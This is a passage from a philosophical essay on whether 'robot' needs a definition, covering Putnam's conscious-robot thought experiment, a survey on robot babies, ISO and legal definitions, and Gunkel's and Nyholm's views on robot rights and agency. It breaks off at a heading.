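Rogers Albritton, who replied to Putnam at the same symposium in *Mere Robots and Others*, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote". Albritton began with Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another human being is an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that the person has one. In the surrounding passage, which *Human Beings and Automatons* quotes, Wittgenstein asks what anyone could learn from hearing that a friend "isn't an automaton". He answers that they would learn, at most, that the friend always behaves like a human being and not now and then like a machine. On this view, we don't first conclude that other people have minds and then treat them accordingly. Albritton had misgivings about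 the remark, but thought that if something like it was right, so was the main lesson of Putnam's paper for the problem of other minds.

Albritton was more doubtful about the robot. He thought that the notion of a robot psychologically isomorphic to us presupposes much about human beings that is not obviously true. This complaint is fair, because Putnam specifies Oscar by reference to the laws of human psychology, which nobody could write down then or can write down now. Albritton also found the assumption about physical explanation neither clear nor plausible. Even if he granted both and imagined that such a robot "talks" incessantly, he would say only that we might "helplessly" accept it as one of us, whatever that amounts to. If he is right, accepting Oscar may be less of a decision than Putnam supposed. People could start talking to Oscar as they talk to each other without weighing any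 reasons, and still wonder afterwards whether they had made a mistake.

### Which word is unclear

Even if engineers agreed on an exact definition of "robot" and Oscar satisfied it, we would be no closer to knowing whether he is conscious. The gap that Putnam found is in the word "conscious", and the sentence "Oscar is conscious" doesn't contain the word "robot". By contrast, a definition could settle whether a piloted drone is a robot, but hardly anyone is unsure whether it has feelings.

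Oscar is a borderline case of "conscious" because people have always applied the word to beings with both a certain psychology and a certain kind of body. His psychology matches ours completely, but he does not have that kind of body. This does not make him half conscious, whereas a man of 1.8 metres is a borderline case of "tall" because he is somewhere in the middle of a scale. More measurement would not help in either case, and with Oscar we cannot say what we would be measuring.

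The word "robot" matters when Putnam turns from Oscar to robots in general. At first he limits himself to robots "of the kind described", and says that the statement that they are conscious has no truth value. In the paper's last paragraph he drops this qualification and prefers to extend our concept "so that robots are conscious". Read literally, this would include Shannon's mice if they count as robots, though Putnam had said that nobody thinks the mice are conscious.

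In *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds*, Berk (2022) attacks this looser version. He objects that if we can choose to call a fairly sophisticated robot conscious, nothing stops us from saying the same of a simple machine or a carved stone. He says we should then probably grant consciousness to any machine that can manipulate its surroundings, and that once a fork or a pulley can be conscious, the word no longer means anything.

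The objection does not apply to the case Putnam described. He included Oscar because Oscar differs from us only in what he is made of. A pulley differs from us in almost every other way as well, and it has no psychology to compare with ours. So Putnam's reason for including Oscar is not a reason to include the pulley. Berk's slippery slope starts only when "robot" replaces "robot psychologically isomorphic to a human being". Putnam could have prevented the misunderstanding by repeating that qualification, without defining "robot".

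Berk also proposes an alternative, based on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers' theory that things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking, known as the extended mind. A Scrabble player who shuffles the tiles on the rack to find a word is thinking partly with the tiles. Berk suggests asking whether a kind of object would keep its purpose if human beings disappeared, and whether human consciousness could go on as it does now if the objects disappeared. Fitbits would lose their purpose without us, and our civilisation would collapse without the crops we have bred, so he counts both as extensions of human consciousness. He excludes statues because we would get on much the same without them. Berk would treat robots as products of an extended human consciousness, which he thinks we can do without granting them a full human consciousness of their own.

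This test shows whether a kind of thing and human life depend on each other, but not whether the thing feels. Cattle would pass as easily as crops, since people bred them and rely heavily on them, yet a cow feels its own pain. Oscar could also feel his own pain, however much he owed to the people who built him.

### Asking people about robot babies

Putnam relied on what speakers of English would say about his two artefacts, but he did not survey them. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, asked people about similar pairs. They too worked without a definition of "robot". They accept that a human being may count as a machine, and that a baby grown from an egg and sperm built out of basic molecules would be both an artefact and a person. Since neither "machine" nor "artefact" marks the boundary they are interested in, they limit the question to robots made of silicon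 and steel. They add that what matters is the seat of the mind, and they see no reason to doubt that a metal body with a normal human brain would feel.

In their first study, participants read about Kymoto, a fictional Japanese company that makes robot babies for training teenagers in childcare. The robots have silicon chips instead of neurons. They cry when somebody pinches them, moisture forms on their foreheads in the sun, and they need their nappies changed. Nobody could tell one from a real baby by spending a day with it. Kymoto had earlier built robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps that were just as convincing.

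The participants then judged each robot alongside its living counterpart. For example, they read that a bee stings both Jane, a normal two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, her robot double. They then rated the statements "Jane-R feels a sensation of pain" and "Jane feels a sensation of pain" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Other questions were about itches, warmth and pressure. Each participant gave 32 ratings, one for each of the four sensations in the robot and living versions of four kinds of creature.

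McLaughlin and Rose recruited 100 paid workers through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 81 who answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Participants were much more willing to attribute sensations to the organisms than to the robots, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1, 80) = 249.36, p < .001). Whether the subject was a robot or an organism accounted for about three quarters of the variation left after setting aside the other effects in the design (partial eta squared = .757). About 78 per cent of participants thought the Kymoto story was at least possible.

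A second study tested whether people more inclined to reflect would respond differently. It used the same story with 200 new participants, of whom 170 remained after the same exclusions, and added the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles with intuitive but wrong answers. Those who solved every puzzle tended to be less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, though the effect was small (partial eta squared .017). So the first result was probably not just a hasty reaction that reflection would remove.

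Participants treated hardware differently from flesh, but this does not contradict Putnam, who was answering a different question. He claimed that the meaning of "alive" does not force us to deny that a hardware robot is alive. Someone can accept that and still believe that Jane-R feels no pain, just as someone can believe there is no life on Mars without finding the idea of it contradictory. McLaughlin and Rose agree with Putnam this far. They hold that a conscious silicon robot is coherently conceivable, and say that their results do not support the view that the concept of consciousness requires a biological body.

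The survey could not have detected the gap Putnam believed in, either. A participant who thought there was no answer until people decided how to treat robots had no way to say so. The scale lacked a midpoint, so everyone had to lean towards agreement or disagreement. The robots were also less like us than Oscar, who matches us in psychological organisation. They matched babies and koalas in outward behaviour, but the story does not specify whether the robot babies shared our psychological organisation. McLaughlin and Rose recognise this limit. They would like to know whether people think material matters even when the organisation is the same, but expect the idea would be hard to explain to participants who have studied neither philosophy nor psychology.

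The studies do show that many people treat what a thing is made of as evidence about whether it feels, even when it behaves exactly as a feeling thing would. This fits Putnam's explanation of why some people find it obvious that Oscar is a machine. It also weakens any claim that ordinary speakers would welcome his proposal to extend the concept.

A survey of this sort cannot show whether the speakers are right. Turing had already mocked the idea of using a Gallup poll to settle whether machines think, and McLaughlin and Rose admit that ordinary people can be mistaken, though they think anyone who rejects the common view has to show why. One of their own results supports this caution, since more participants attributed the sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby or the robot koala, and McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think a Venus flytrap feels anything.

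They disagree more deeply with Putnam about whether a robot's feeling is something we decide or discover. They think that whether silicon and steel can support feeling depends on the laws of nature, and that the question is still open. They compare a feeling robot to a machine that sends signals faster than light, which we can describe but may never be able to build. They also hold that moral status depends on mental abilities alone, so a robot that could feel pain would deserve humane treatment, and a community that had decided to regard it as a machine would be wronging it. Putnam cannot make this criticism before the community decides, because on his view there is not yet a fact about the robot's pain for the community to overlook.

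## Attempts at a definition by engineers and lawyers, 1979 to 2026

Putnam could leave "robot" almost undefined because Oscar was imaginary, but engineers and lawyers have to deal with machines that already exist. A trade association wants to count the robots its members sell, and a customs officer has to decide what duty to charge on a toy robot. Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation made the first industrial robots, said that he couldn't define a robot but knew one when he saw one. This worked well enough while nearly every robot was an arm on a factory floor, but it is less help to someone who has to write a rule for other people to apply.

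Engelberger managed without a definition of "robot", but several people and organisations have tried to write one. Durt was willing to grant that a precise definition may be out of reach, and their attempts bear on that point.

### Four definitions and six machines

In 1979 the Robot Institute of America, a trade association, defined a robot as "a reprogrammable, multifunctional manipulator" that moves materials, parts, tools or special devices through programmed motions to do a variety of tasks. The definition suited an industry that sold mechanical arms and wanted to set them apart from older factory machinery. "Reprogrammable" excluded machines that could only repeat the motion their builders gave them, and "multifunctional" excluded machines with a single task, such as filling bottles. Japanese industry at the time also counted simple handling devices that a worker operated by hand, so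 comparisons of American and Japanese robot totals meant little until those devices were excluded from the count.

The current standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot more broadly, as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. "Actuated" means moved by motors or some other source of power. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. ISO calls a mechanism that uses robotic technology but doesn't meet this definition a "robotic device", and gives a teleoperated manipulator as an example.

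Many roboticists define a robot more briefly as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. Its sensors detect its surroundings, a computer selects an action, and motors carry it out.

Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, proposed a definition for lawyers in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2013). They define a robot as a constructed system that "displays both physical and mental agency" but is not alive in the biological sense. The system only has to appear to an outside observer to have agency, so a machine that moves about and seems to make sensible decisions qualifies, however it works internally. The definition excludes software that does nothing in the physical world.

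The table applies the four definitions to the same six machines. The welding arm repeats a recorded path and does not sense the metal in front of it. The dishwasher measures how dirty its water is and extends the wash if necessary, and the traffic signal detects waiting cars. A pilot steers the drone at every moment. The car drives itself, and the chatbot is only software.

| Machine | Robot Institute of America | ISO | Sense, think, act | Richards and Smart |
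|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Yes | Yes, if tracking its own joints counts as sensing | No, or barely | Doubtful |
| Dishwasher | No | Probably not | Yes, on a loose reading | Probably not |
| Traffic signal | No | No | Yes, on a loose reading | Probably not |
| Piloted drone | No | No | No | Depends on whether the observer knows about the pilot |
| Self-driving car | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
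| Chatbot | No | No | Only if handling text counts as sensing and acting | No |

No machine gets a plain "yes" in every column. The welding arm and the self-driving car come closest, but each fails a definition that the other passes. The Robot Institute's definition excludes the car because it is not a manipulator, while the arm has trouble meeting "sense, think, act" because it doesn't sense its surroundings.

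That formula also covers dishwashers and traffic signals. A defender could reply that thinking must involve more than comparing a reading with a threshold, but a stricter requirement for thinking would exclude more working robots.

ISO defines an industrial robot in its own entry as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that is programmable in three or more axes. This is close to the 1979 definition and doesn't mention autonomy. The entries for service robots and medical robots, by contrast, use the general definition of "robot". So a blind welding arm counts as an industrial robot even if someone doubts that it has the autonomy the general definition requires.

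The committee is now revising the standard. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the general definition word for word and adds a note that robots can be industrial, service or medical, which makes it clear that the arms count as robots. Another note allows a mobile robot to have remote control as well as autonomous operation, so a drone that can fly home by itself is still a robot when a pilot takes over. Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026.

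Neither edition specifies how much autonomy a machine needs to count as a robot. ISO notes only that the degree of autonomy can be evaluated by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. If a manufacturer adds automatic functions to a piloted drone one by one, the standard can be used to classify the drone at the start and end of the process, but not in between.

### Definitions that include agency

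The Robot Institute's definition and the standard's definition both describe a mechanism and what it does, so someone can accept either and still ask whether robots are agents. Richards and Smart include agency in their definition, but require only that a robot appear to have it.

A more recent definition goes further. In *Robotic capabilities framework*, Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2025) wanted a common vocabulary for people planning to bring robots into workplaces such as aircraft maintenance. The robotics engineers, design researchers and practitioners in their group disagreed about what a robot is, and they found no consensus in the existing literature either. After two focus groups and many individual discussions over about four months, they settled on a working definition of robots as "physical, mechanical, and artificial agents" that can sense the world, reason to make decisions,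 change their behaviour accordingly, and interact with their surroundings to perform actions purposefully.

The group explains that it chose "agents" to emphasise that interactions between people and robots are relational and complex, and kept the three adjectives to prevent misunderstandings about what robots are. So the word was a compromise that suited the group's work, not a conclusion drawn from examining a sample of robots.

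Their own results show how loosely the definition fits. Three experts used the group's vocabulary to describe four commercial machines, including Digit, a two-legged humanoid that carries goods in warehouses. Under "Reason", all three wrote "No" for Digit. The definition requires a robot to reason, so taken literally, their answers mean that Digit is not a robot. The verdicts on the other machines were mixed. One expert credited the inspection robot ANYmal with some reasoning because it can read dials and valve positions, while another wrote "No". The experts may have set a higher standard for reasoning than the group intended. Either way, nobody concluded that Digit was not a robot.

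The welding arm raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. It is a clear example of a robot, yet it is barely an agent even by undemanding standards. Pettit's little machine at least looks for objects and responds to what it finds, but the arm goes through its motions whether or not there is a car body in front of it. Engineers who care about this difference have begun to use other words for it. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, report that researchers have no agreed definition of "physical AI" either, and propose defining it as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. An arm that replays a recorded path has no model of what it is welding and gets no feedback from it, so it falls outside that class, or at best on its edge, even though it is still a robot.

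"Robot" and "agent" are therefore different classifications. A definition that merges them must either exclude some machines that are clearly robots or count merely replaying a motion as agency.

### Robots in American courts

Judges have dealt with robots since at least 1958, usually without a statutory definition. For *Robots in American Law*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2016) and a team of research assistants looked through hundreds of cases spanning nearly sixty years. Calo concluded that judges and lawyers on the whole have poor and increasingly outdated views about robots.

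In one of the earliest cases, a customs court had to decide whether an imported toy, a "mechanical walking robot", was a doll and so qualified for a lower rate of duty. Robohub's *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (2016), in which Calo retells some of the cases for general readers, describes the court's reasoning. A doll had to represent something animate, and the court reasoned that the toy represented only a robot, even though a robot itself represents a human being.

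Dictionaries did not always help. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), a report on Calo's paper, mentions a case that compared two dictionary definitions. Webster's defined a robot as a device that does what we ordinarily expect of human beings, or that seems to operate with almost human intelligence. Funk & Wagnalls defined it as an automaton that does all the hard work, and hence a person "who works mechanically and heartlessly". The first definition emphasises what robots share with us, while the second emphasises what they lack. Mays had found his answer in a single dictionary, but a court with these two could have found support for either side.

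In 1987 a Maryland court considered the life-size mechanical puppets that sing and dance at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants. The state taxed food sold where customers get a "performance", and the court discussed at length why a machine lacked the spontaneity that a performance requires. In *White v. Samsung* (1993), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a robot in an advertisement represented Vanna White, a television game show hostess, and so infringed her right to control the commercial use of her identity. The majority thought the robot did represent her, but a dissenting judge objected that nobody could reasonably confuse the two.

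The legal dispute in these cases was about the words "doll", "performance" and "represent". One could ask whether the puppets were performing, or whether Oscar was conscious, without knowing exactly which things count as robots. In many other cases, it hardly mattered that a robot was involved. A cameraman was hurt when a robotic lawnmower malfunctioned on the set of the film *Maximum Overdrive*, and Calo writes in his summary on Robohub that a falling stage light would have raised basically the same legal issue.

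One court managed without a definition of "robot". The Columbus-America Discovery Group had found the wreck of the steamship *Central America* nearly one and a half miles down and wanted to keep rival salvors away. Normally a salvor had to take possession of a wreck by sending divers or raising it, but the company had sent a machine with cameras and mechanical arms. The court allowed possession at a distance, or "telepossession", if the salvor had located the wreck, could see it in real time, had placed nearby a robot that could handle objects there, and intended to exercise control.

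Robohub calls the machine an autonomous robot, but also quotes Calo's description of it manipulating things at the direction of people. If people directed it throughout, the international standard would now class it as a "robotic device" and not a robot. This would not affect the salvage claim, because the court cared about what the company could see and do on the seabed, and a machine steered by people serves that purpose equally well.

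Calo mainly objects to how judges picture robots, not to the lack of a definition. In a talk at the Strauss Center, he said that the case law tends to treat robots as having no discretion. Many modern machines have to respond to changing surroundings, and a judge who assumes that no robot can do anything unplanned will misjudge them. A definition wouldn't correct this mistake, because the judge would still need to learn something about the machines.

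### Regulating verbs

Legislators have to decide what a law will cover before a dispute over a particular machine arises. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that legislators often get this wrong. The title refers to laws so broad that they may already treat some people as robots. Casey and Lemley suggest that a California law on social media bots defines "bot" so broadly that someone with a phone in their pocket might count as one. Federal motor vehicle safety standards, by contrast, are too narrow. They presume that only humans drive, so they may end up excluding robots, which Casey and Lemley expect to be the best drivers on the road.

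Insurance Journal (2019) reported further examples from the article before it appeared in print. A cybersecurity statute of the 1980s protected "federal interest computers". Its drafters did not foresee how many things would contain a computer, and the statute now covers many refrigerators. Some American laws define the driver of a car by where a person sits, so someone in the front seat of a fully automated vehicle may be its driver, and liable for what it hits, even if asleep.

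Casey and Lemley conclude that there may be no right definition to find for technologies that have so many sides and change so quickly. They recommend that laws regulate behaviour instead of things where possible, or "verbs, not nouns". For example, the federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 was aimed at the programs that ticket touts use to buy up seats. Congress restricted efforts to get round the security measures on ticket sites, without trying to define such a program. A tout who got round them by hand would do the same harm.

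Where a law must distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley propose that courts identify robots case by case, an approach they call "Turing's Razor". They offer six functional criteria to guide these judgments, which they think courts are generally better placed to make than legislators. If there has to be a definition, they want regulators to write a short-term one, since an agency can change its rules more easily than a legislature can.

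The name is not quite fair to Turing. They credit him with embracing the "ineffable nature" of robots, but he limited "machine" to digital computers, although he declined to define "think". His example supports stipulating a definition for one purpose at least as well as it supports having no definition.

Case-by-case decisions also have drawbacks. A company designing a product wants to know beforehand whether a law will apply to it, but no court will have ruled on it yet. Calo's findings also suggest that if judges imagine every robot as a machine without discretion, their sense of what a robot looks like may be a poor basis for a law. The six criteria are presumably meant to constrain that sense, but judges would still have to apply them to machines they don't understand.

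The advice to regulate verbs is stronger, and two recent bills in the United States Congress support it. In November 2025 Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act to reduce the security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. It covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs, "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks what this means for "mermaids", robots with two arms that move on wheels. They can leak data or let in an intruder as easily as a machine with legs. The GUARD Act of 2026 is clearer but works less well, because it covers humanoids and quadrupeds that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", which excludes mermaids and any robot with six legs.

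The Foundation for American Innovation sees this as a reason to write better definitions, and has published a classification of robots with wording that legislators can use in bills. But defining a robot's shape more precisely would not help, because the senators are worried about data and remote access. A rule about those would apply to a robot without anyone having to decide whether it looks human.

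Verbs can be vague too. A court may have to decide what counts as driving, or as getting round a security measure. The advantage is that these hard cases concern the conduct the law regulates rather than a machine's physical features, such as how many legs it has.

### Working together with a loose word

A loose definition can also be useful. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how professional scientists, amateur collectors and trappers had worked together to build up a zoological museum in California. They used the same specimens and maps, although these meant different things to each group. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

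Ianniello and colleagues intend their vocabulary of robot capabilities to be usable by people from different professions, even if they interpret its terms differently. An engineer can read "sense" as a list of cameras and encoders, and a nurse can read it as noticing that a bottle is empty, but they can still discuss whether a robot on the ward should have that capability. The researchers tried the vocabulary with 35 students in an interdisciplinary course, who had 45 minutes to describe a robot of their own after a 15-minute explanation. One group designed a machine for a children's hospital that would measure, warm and portion out breast milk, and decided what to leave to the nurses. No group had to ask for further clarification of the terms.

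This is modest evidence. The researchers say that the session was not a formal test, that no workers had yet helped to define the capabilities, and that they cannot show that the vocabulary led to better designs. The evidence also concerns only the vocabulary, not the word "robot", which the group had found it necessary to define before starting.

The idea seems to apply to "robot" as well. In Vice's *The Sheer Difficulty of Defining What a Robot Is*, Jamie Haines of the Canadian union Unifor said that a robot has several moving arms and must stand behind fencing, so an unmanned vehicle is not a robot. That use of the word makes sense for a union whose members work beside machines that could hit them. A logistics manager might well call the vehicles robots. The two could still talk about "the robots" without trouble as they walked round a plant, because they could point to the machines they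 meant.

If they signed an agreement that all robots must stand behind fences, the looseness that had helped them to talk would leave them with different ideas of what they had agreed to. Ianniello and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem when their experts disagreed about whether a light on a robot counts as communication. The researchers welcome the ambiguity because it exposed hidden assumptions, but they also recommend adding short prompts to clarify each term.

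### Vague, multipurpose or indefinable

Some of these disagreements come from vagueness. Stretch, a warehouse robot made by Boston Dynamics, picks which box to move next. One of the experts counted this as making a decision, another wrote "No", and the third called it low-level. They could have agreed on everything the robot does and still differed over whether it counts as making a decision. "A degree of autonomy" in the international standard has similar borderline cases, and so does "mental agency", which also depends on who is watching.

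Most of the failures, however, come from definitions that give a definite answer, but the wrong one for a purpose their writers hadn't considered or a machine they hadn't foreseen. The Robot Institute's definition clearly excludes the self-driving car, the old statute clearly covered the refrigerator, and the GUARD Act clearly doesn't cover the six-legged robot. More exact wording would not have prevented these failures.

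It is easy to write a precise definition of "robot." "A powered machine with at least three programmable joints" leaves very little open, and the standard's entry for industrial robots is similar. But this definition includes some machines nobody calls robots and excludes the robot vacuum cleaner. As with the piloted drone, a definition that settles every case has to go beyond ordinary usage.

A single definition also can't suit everybody. A statistician measuring factory automation has reason to leave out machines that a worker steers by hand. An aviation authority may want the same rules for a piloted drone and a self-flying one, because either can hit an airliner. If they had to share a definition of "robot", one of them would have to count or regulate the wrong things. Each can have a definition that is exact enough for its own purpose, though someone may later build a machine that doesn't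 fit it.

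## Gunkel and Nyholm leave the word open, and a reviewer objects

David Gunkel and Sven Nyholm both looked at existing definitions of "robot" and declined to choose one. A statistician or an aviation authority can choose a definition that suits a particular task, but Gunkel and Nyholm were each writing about the ethics of robots in general, so they had no single task to guide the choice. Gunkel found the word's unsettled meaning worth studying, while Nyholm thought that most of his arguments didn't need a settled one.

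### Gunkel's moving target

Gunkel, a professor of media studies at Northern Illinois University, opens *Robot Rights* (2018) by discussing the word "robot". He begins with science fiction, goes on to what he calls "indeterminate determinations", and then treats the robot as a "moving target". In a 2020 interview on the Machine Ethics podcast, *Robot Rights with David Gunkel*, he compared "robot" and "artificial intelligence" to time in Augustine's *Confessions*, saying that we all more or less know what they are until somebody asks us to define them.

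One of Gunkel's reasons for leaving the word open is historical. The word comes from a play by Čapek, and Gunkel argues that nobody can separate the robots engineers build from the fiction that gave them their name. Čapek's robots were servants who rose against their masters, and Gunkel thinks this pattern has shaped later legal and moral writing as well as later fiction. DeFalco makes a related claim in *Reading Robots*, that all robots, fictional or actual, are designed representations that people can "read".

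Another reason is the variety of things called robots. Nyholm et al. (2023), citing *Robot Rights*, report in *Social Robots and Society* that researchers struggle to say what these things have in common. They add that some common definitions include smartphones, which don't intuitively seem to be robots. Gunkel, however, told the podcast that a smartphone is a really good example of a personal robot, an idea he borrowed from his colleague Joanna Bryson. It doesn't walk about, but it gives its owner the support, connection and information that a robot companion provides in fiction.

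Someone who rejects a definition of "robot" because it includes phones is thinking of what a machine can physically do, while Gunkel is thinking of the part a machine plays in a person's life. They are using the word in different senses, so their disagreement comes from ambiguity and not from a borderline case.

Gunkel also finds it hard to distinguish robots from artificial intelligence. In another interview, the Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), he asked whether a cloud-based application is a robot or just AI. People usually answer by asking whether it has a body. He called this distinction useful but troubling, since even the cloud has a body, made of servers, wires and fibre cables. He is right about the servers, but someone who requires a robot to have a body probably means one that it senses and moves with, and a web crawler doesn't use its server that way.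 Specifying what kind of body a robot needs would answer his objection.

What counts as a robot can also change over time. The interviewer in Public Seminar's *What Makes Something a Robot* (2017) brings up a definition by Bernard Roth that makes sense of such changes. If, for example, people keep the name for machines doing work they still associate with human beings, a machine could stop being a robot because people had got used to it, even though its parts were the same. A definition that only listed parts would miss this change.

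Gunkel tolerates the loose use of "robot" partly because he has to, but he also finds it instructive. He described *Robot Rights* as a massive literature review, and that literature used "robot" and "AI" interchangeably, without any rigour. He needed terms flexible enough to follow writers from many different fields. But he also said that he handles such words by studying how they have evolved and how society, politics and culture have shaped them. The changes in meaning are evidence for that kind of study, and tidying up the word beforehand would hide them.

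Gunkel doesn't rule out defining the word. His first task in *Introduction*, the first chapter of *How to Survive a Robot Invasion* (2019), is to define "robot". He says there that what is and is not a robot "needs to be clearly described and characterized".

### Precision about rights

Gunkel is much stricter about "rights". In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, an essay in The MIT Press Reader, he says that we should define rights before we consider whether robots can and should have them. He recommends the analysis of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. Gunkel told the Machine Ethics podcast that without such an analysis, the two sides argue fiercely without talking about the same thing. Both tend to assume that robot rights must be human rights, such as the right to vote.

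The same can happen with "robot". *Robot Rights* sorts the debate into four positions, according to whether robots can have rights and whether they should. Ignas Kalpokas, reviewing the book on LSE Blogs, explains that people who answer "no" to both questions usually think of robots as tools made for human use, while those who answer "yes" to both are mostly thinking of future robots that have feelings and free will. The two camps could agree about every actual and possible machine, so a survey that follows each writer's use of "robot" may report a disagreement where there is none.

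Schroeder avoids much of this trouble with a footnote in *Robots and Rights*. He says there is no generally accepted definition of "robot" and gives a working definition of robots as computer-controlled machines that resemble living creatures by moving independently and performing complex actions. The footnote doesn't define "complex", but a reader knows that his conclusions aren't about phones. Gunkel couldn't have imposed such a definition on the writers he was surveying, but he could have noted which machines each of them had in mind.

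Gunkel's own answer to the question of rights depends less on the word "robot". According to Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights*, he argues in the last chapter of the book for a relational approach to the status of robots instead of an ontological one, which would start from what robots are. He takes this approach from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who based ethics on the encounter with another being. In a passage that Kalpokas quotes, Gunkel says that we first experience any other entity, whether a person, an animal or a domestic robot, "in relationship to us", and then have to decide how to respond to it.

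Gunkel came to the subject from environmental ethics, where this way of thinking is easier to accept. A mountain feels no pain, he told the Sentience Institute, but we may still have responsibilities towards it. If moral status depends on relationships, we needn't decide whether something is a robot before asking how to treat it. We do need to know which relationships count, since a child can be as attached to a teddy bear as to a machine, and a better definition of "robot" wouldn't help with that. Kalpokas points out that the approach still needs a human subject to have the encounter, so it doesn't escape the human-centred thinking that Gunkel criticises in others.

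### Nyholm's argument from examples

In section 1.3 of *Humans and Robots*, Nyholm recognises that most real-world robots don't look like people, or even like what he calls "paradigmatic robots", which resemble people only remotely. Durt says Nyholm then points to various general definitions of "robot" without settling on one.

The 2023 chapter, whose first author is Nyholm, cites his book for the definition that researchers usually give, when they give one. This definition is close to the engineers' "sense, think, act", but adds that the machine is embodied and serves specified tasks. It covers the Roomba, a puck-shaped vacuum cleaner that doesn't look much like a robot from a film.

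Nyholm concluded that "throughout most of this book" it would not matter greatly whether anyone could give a precise definition of everything we might want to call a robot. Morales (2023), in *A Review of Humans and Robots*, describes what he does instead, which is to concentrate on particular kinds of robot that already exist or that we can reasonably expect to build. Together these remarks suggest the following argument, though the numbering and the third premise are a reconstruction:

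1. We can recognise clear examples of robots without a precise definition.
2. Most of the book's claims concern such examples.
3. The truth of a claim about those examples does not depend on where the class of robots ends.

Therefore most of the book does not need a precise definition of "robot".

The first premise is plausible, although one of Nyholm's main examples, the self-driving car, doesn't meet the Robot Institute's definition. Nyholm can dismiss this problem because he could make the same claims about the car without using the word "robot".

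Robotic and ordinary cars will share the roads for some time, and one of Nyholm's recommendations is mandatory speed regulation in the ordinary ones to reduce accidents. To judge that proposal, we need to know how the two kinds of car behave around each other, but we don't need a definition of "robot".

The word "most" leaves open that a definition might matter somewhere, most likely for claims about robots in general. Sand (2020) mentions several of these in *Sven Nyholm*. Nyholm denies that robots can have humanlike minds and that we can meaningfully regard them as moral agents. He also uses Cicero's theory of friendship to argue that robots cannot be "real" friends. These claims aren't about any particular machine, and "cannot" seems to cover robots that nobody has built. To test them, a reader has to know which future machines would count as robots.

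### The self-driving car as an agent

Nyholm's account of agency works best with particular machines. On the scale in his 2017 article, a self-driving car is some way above Pettit's little robot with its bucket. The car pursues a goal, the destination its passenger has chosen. It also responds to the traffic it detects and follows rules, such as stopping at a red light. But its agency is limited to one domain, driving. It acts under supervision, because people can monitor it and stop it. It is also deferential, because it gives way when people with the authority to do so take control or change its instructions.

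Nyholm does not grant the car responsible agency, because we cannot expect it to respond to criticism by defending its driving on principle or improving it. The responsibility has to lie with people, and Sand explains how Nyholm looks for them. Nyholm compares an autonomous vehicle and the people around it to a child and a parent. A child who carries out a parent's instructions acts, but we may hold the parent responsible for the outcome.

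Nyholm then classifies collaborations between humans and robots by asking who supervises the machine, who switches it on, and who monitors its behaviour and understands how it works. Suppose a self-driving taxi hits a cyclist. The passenger started the journey, an engineer was watching from a control room, and the manufacturer knew about a fault in the brakes. These people had different kinds of control, so they may bear different shares of responsibility. Sand thinks this is a convincing case against treating robot agency as all or nothing.

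The account doesn't require a precise definition of "robot". Someone who thinks a robot must have arms will still reach the same answer as everyone else about who was supervising the taxi.

Whether the taxi is an agent is a separate question. According to Sand, Nyholm doubts that it is always clear whether robots are agents, and thinks the question is partly normative, tied to how we should allocate responsibility. Because people so readily see robots as agents, Nyholm recommends a "moderate conservatism", in which we look for acceptable ways to interpret robots as agents of some sort before rejecting the idea.

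Sand asks whether this is defensible, since the only acceptable interpretation of a robot's behaviour might be that it has no agency, whatever people are inclined to think. It's a good question, because a tendency to see agents everywhere is a poor reason for thinking that they are there. Nyholm's scale makes the problem less serious for the taxi. Saying that the taxi has supervised agency limited to driving mostly describes what it does, and someone who dislikes the word "agency" can accept that description.

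### An inner life that is "robotic in nature"

Near the end of the book, Nyholm makes the much more general claim that "the inner life of a robot is robotic in nature", and that we should not confuse it with the inner life of a human being or any nonhuman animal.

Nyholm's discussion of mind-reading, his term for the habit of attributing mental states to people, animals and things, helps explain the claim. He argues that we naturally explain behaviour by the mental states we would expect in a fellow human being. This habit causes problems with a robot such as Sophia, a talking humanoid to which Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship. As Durt reads him, Nyholm resists the tendency to think that robots have minds like ours, but does not argue that robotic minds are impossible.

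This is a sensible warning against misreading Sophia, but as a positive claim about robots it is unclear. Nyholm could mean that robots have thoughts or feelings of an unfamiliar kind, which would be a bold claim about simple robots such as robotic vacuum cleaners. Or he could mean that a robot has only the internal processing that controls its behaviour, in which case it has no inner life in the usual sense. The phrase "robotic in nature" fits both readings. If "robotic" means only "of the kind that robots have", the sentence is true whatever robots are like, so we learn nothing about them from it.

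The comparison with animals makes the claim harder to support. Bees and humans are very different, but on Nyholm's view any inner life they have differs from a robot's. Human culture can't explain this difference, because bees don't have it. The most obvious thing that people and bees share is a living body. If Nyholm thinks the body makes the difference, his position is close to Long's, and he has to face the same hard cases, such as Henrietta after surgeons have replaced most of her with electronic parts. Whether her inner life has become "robotic" is more than a question about a word, because we can learn something about her from Nyholm's claim only if we know whether it applies to her.

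### Durt's objection

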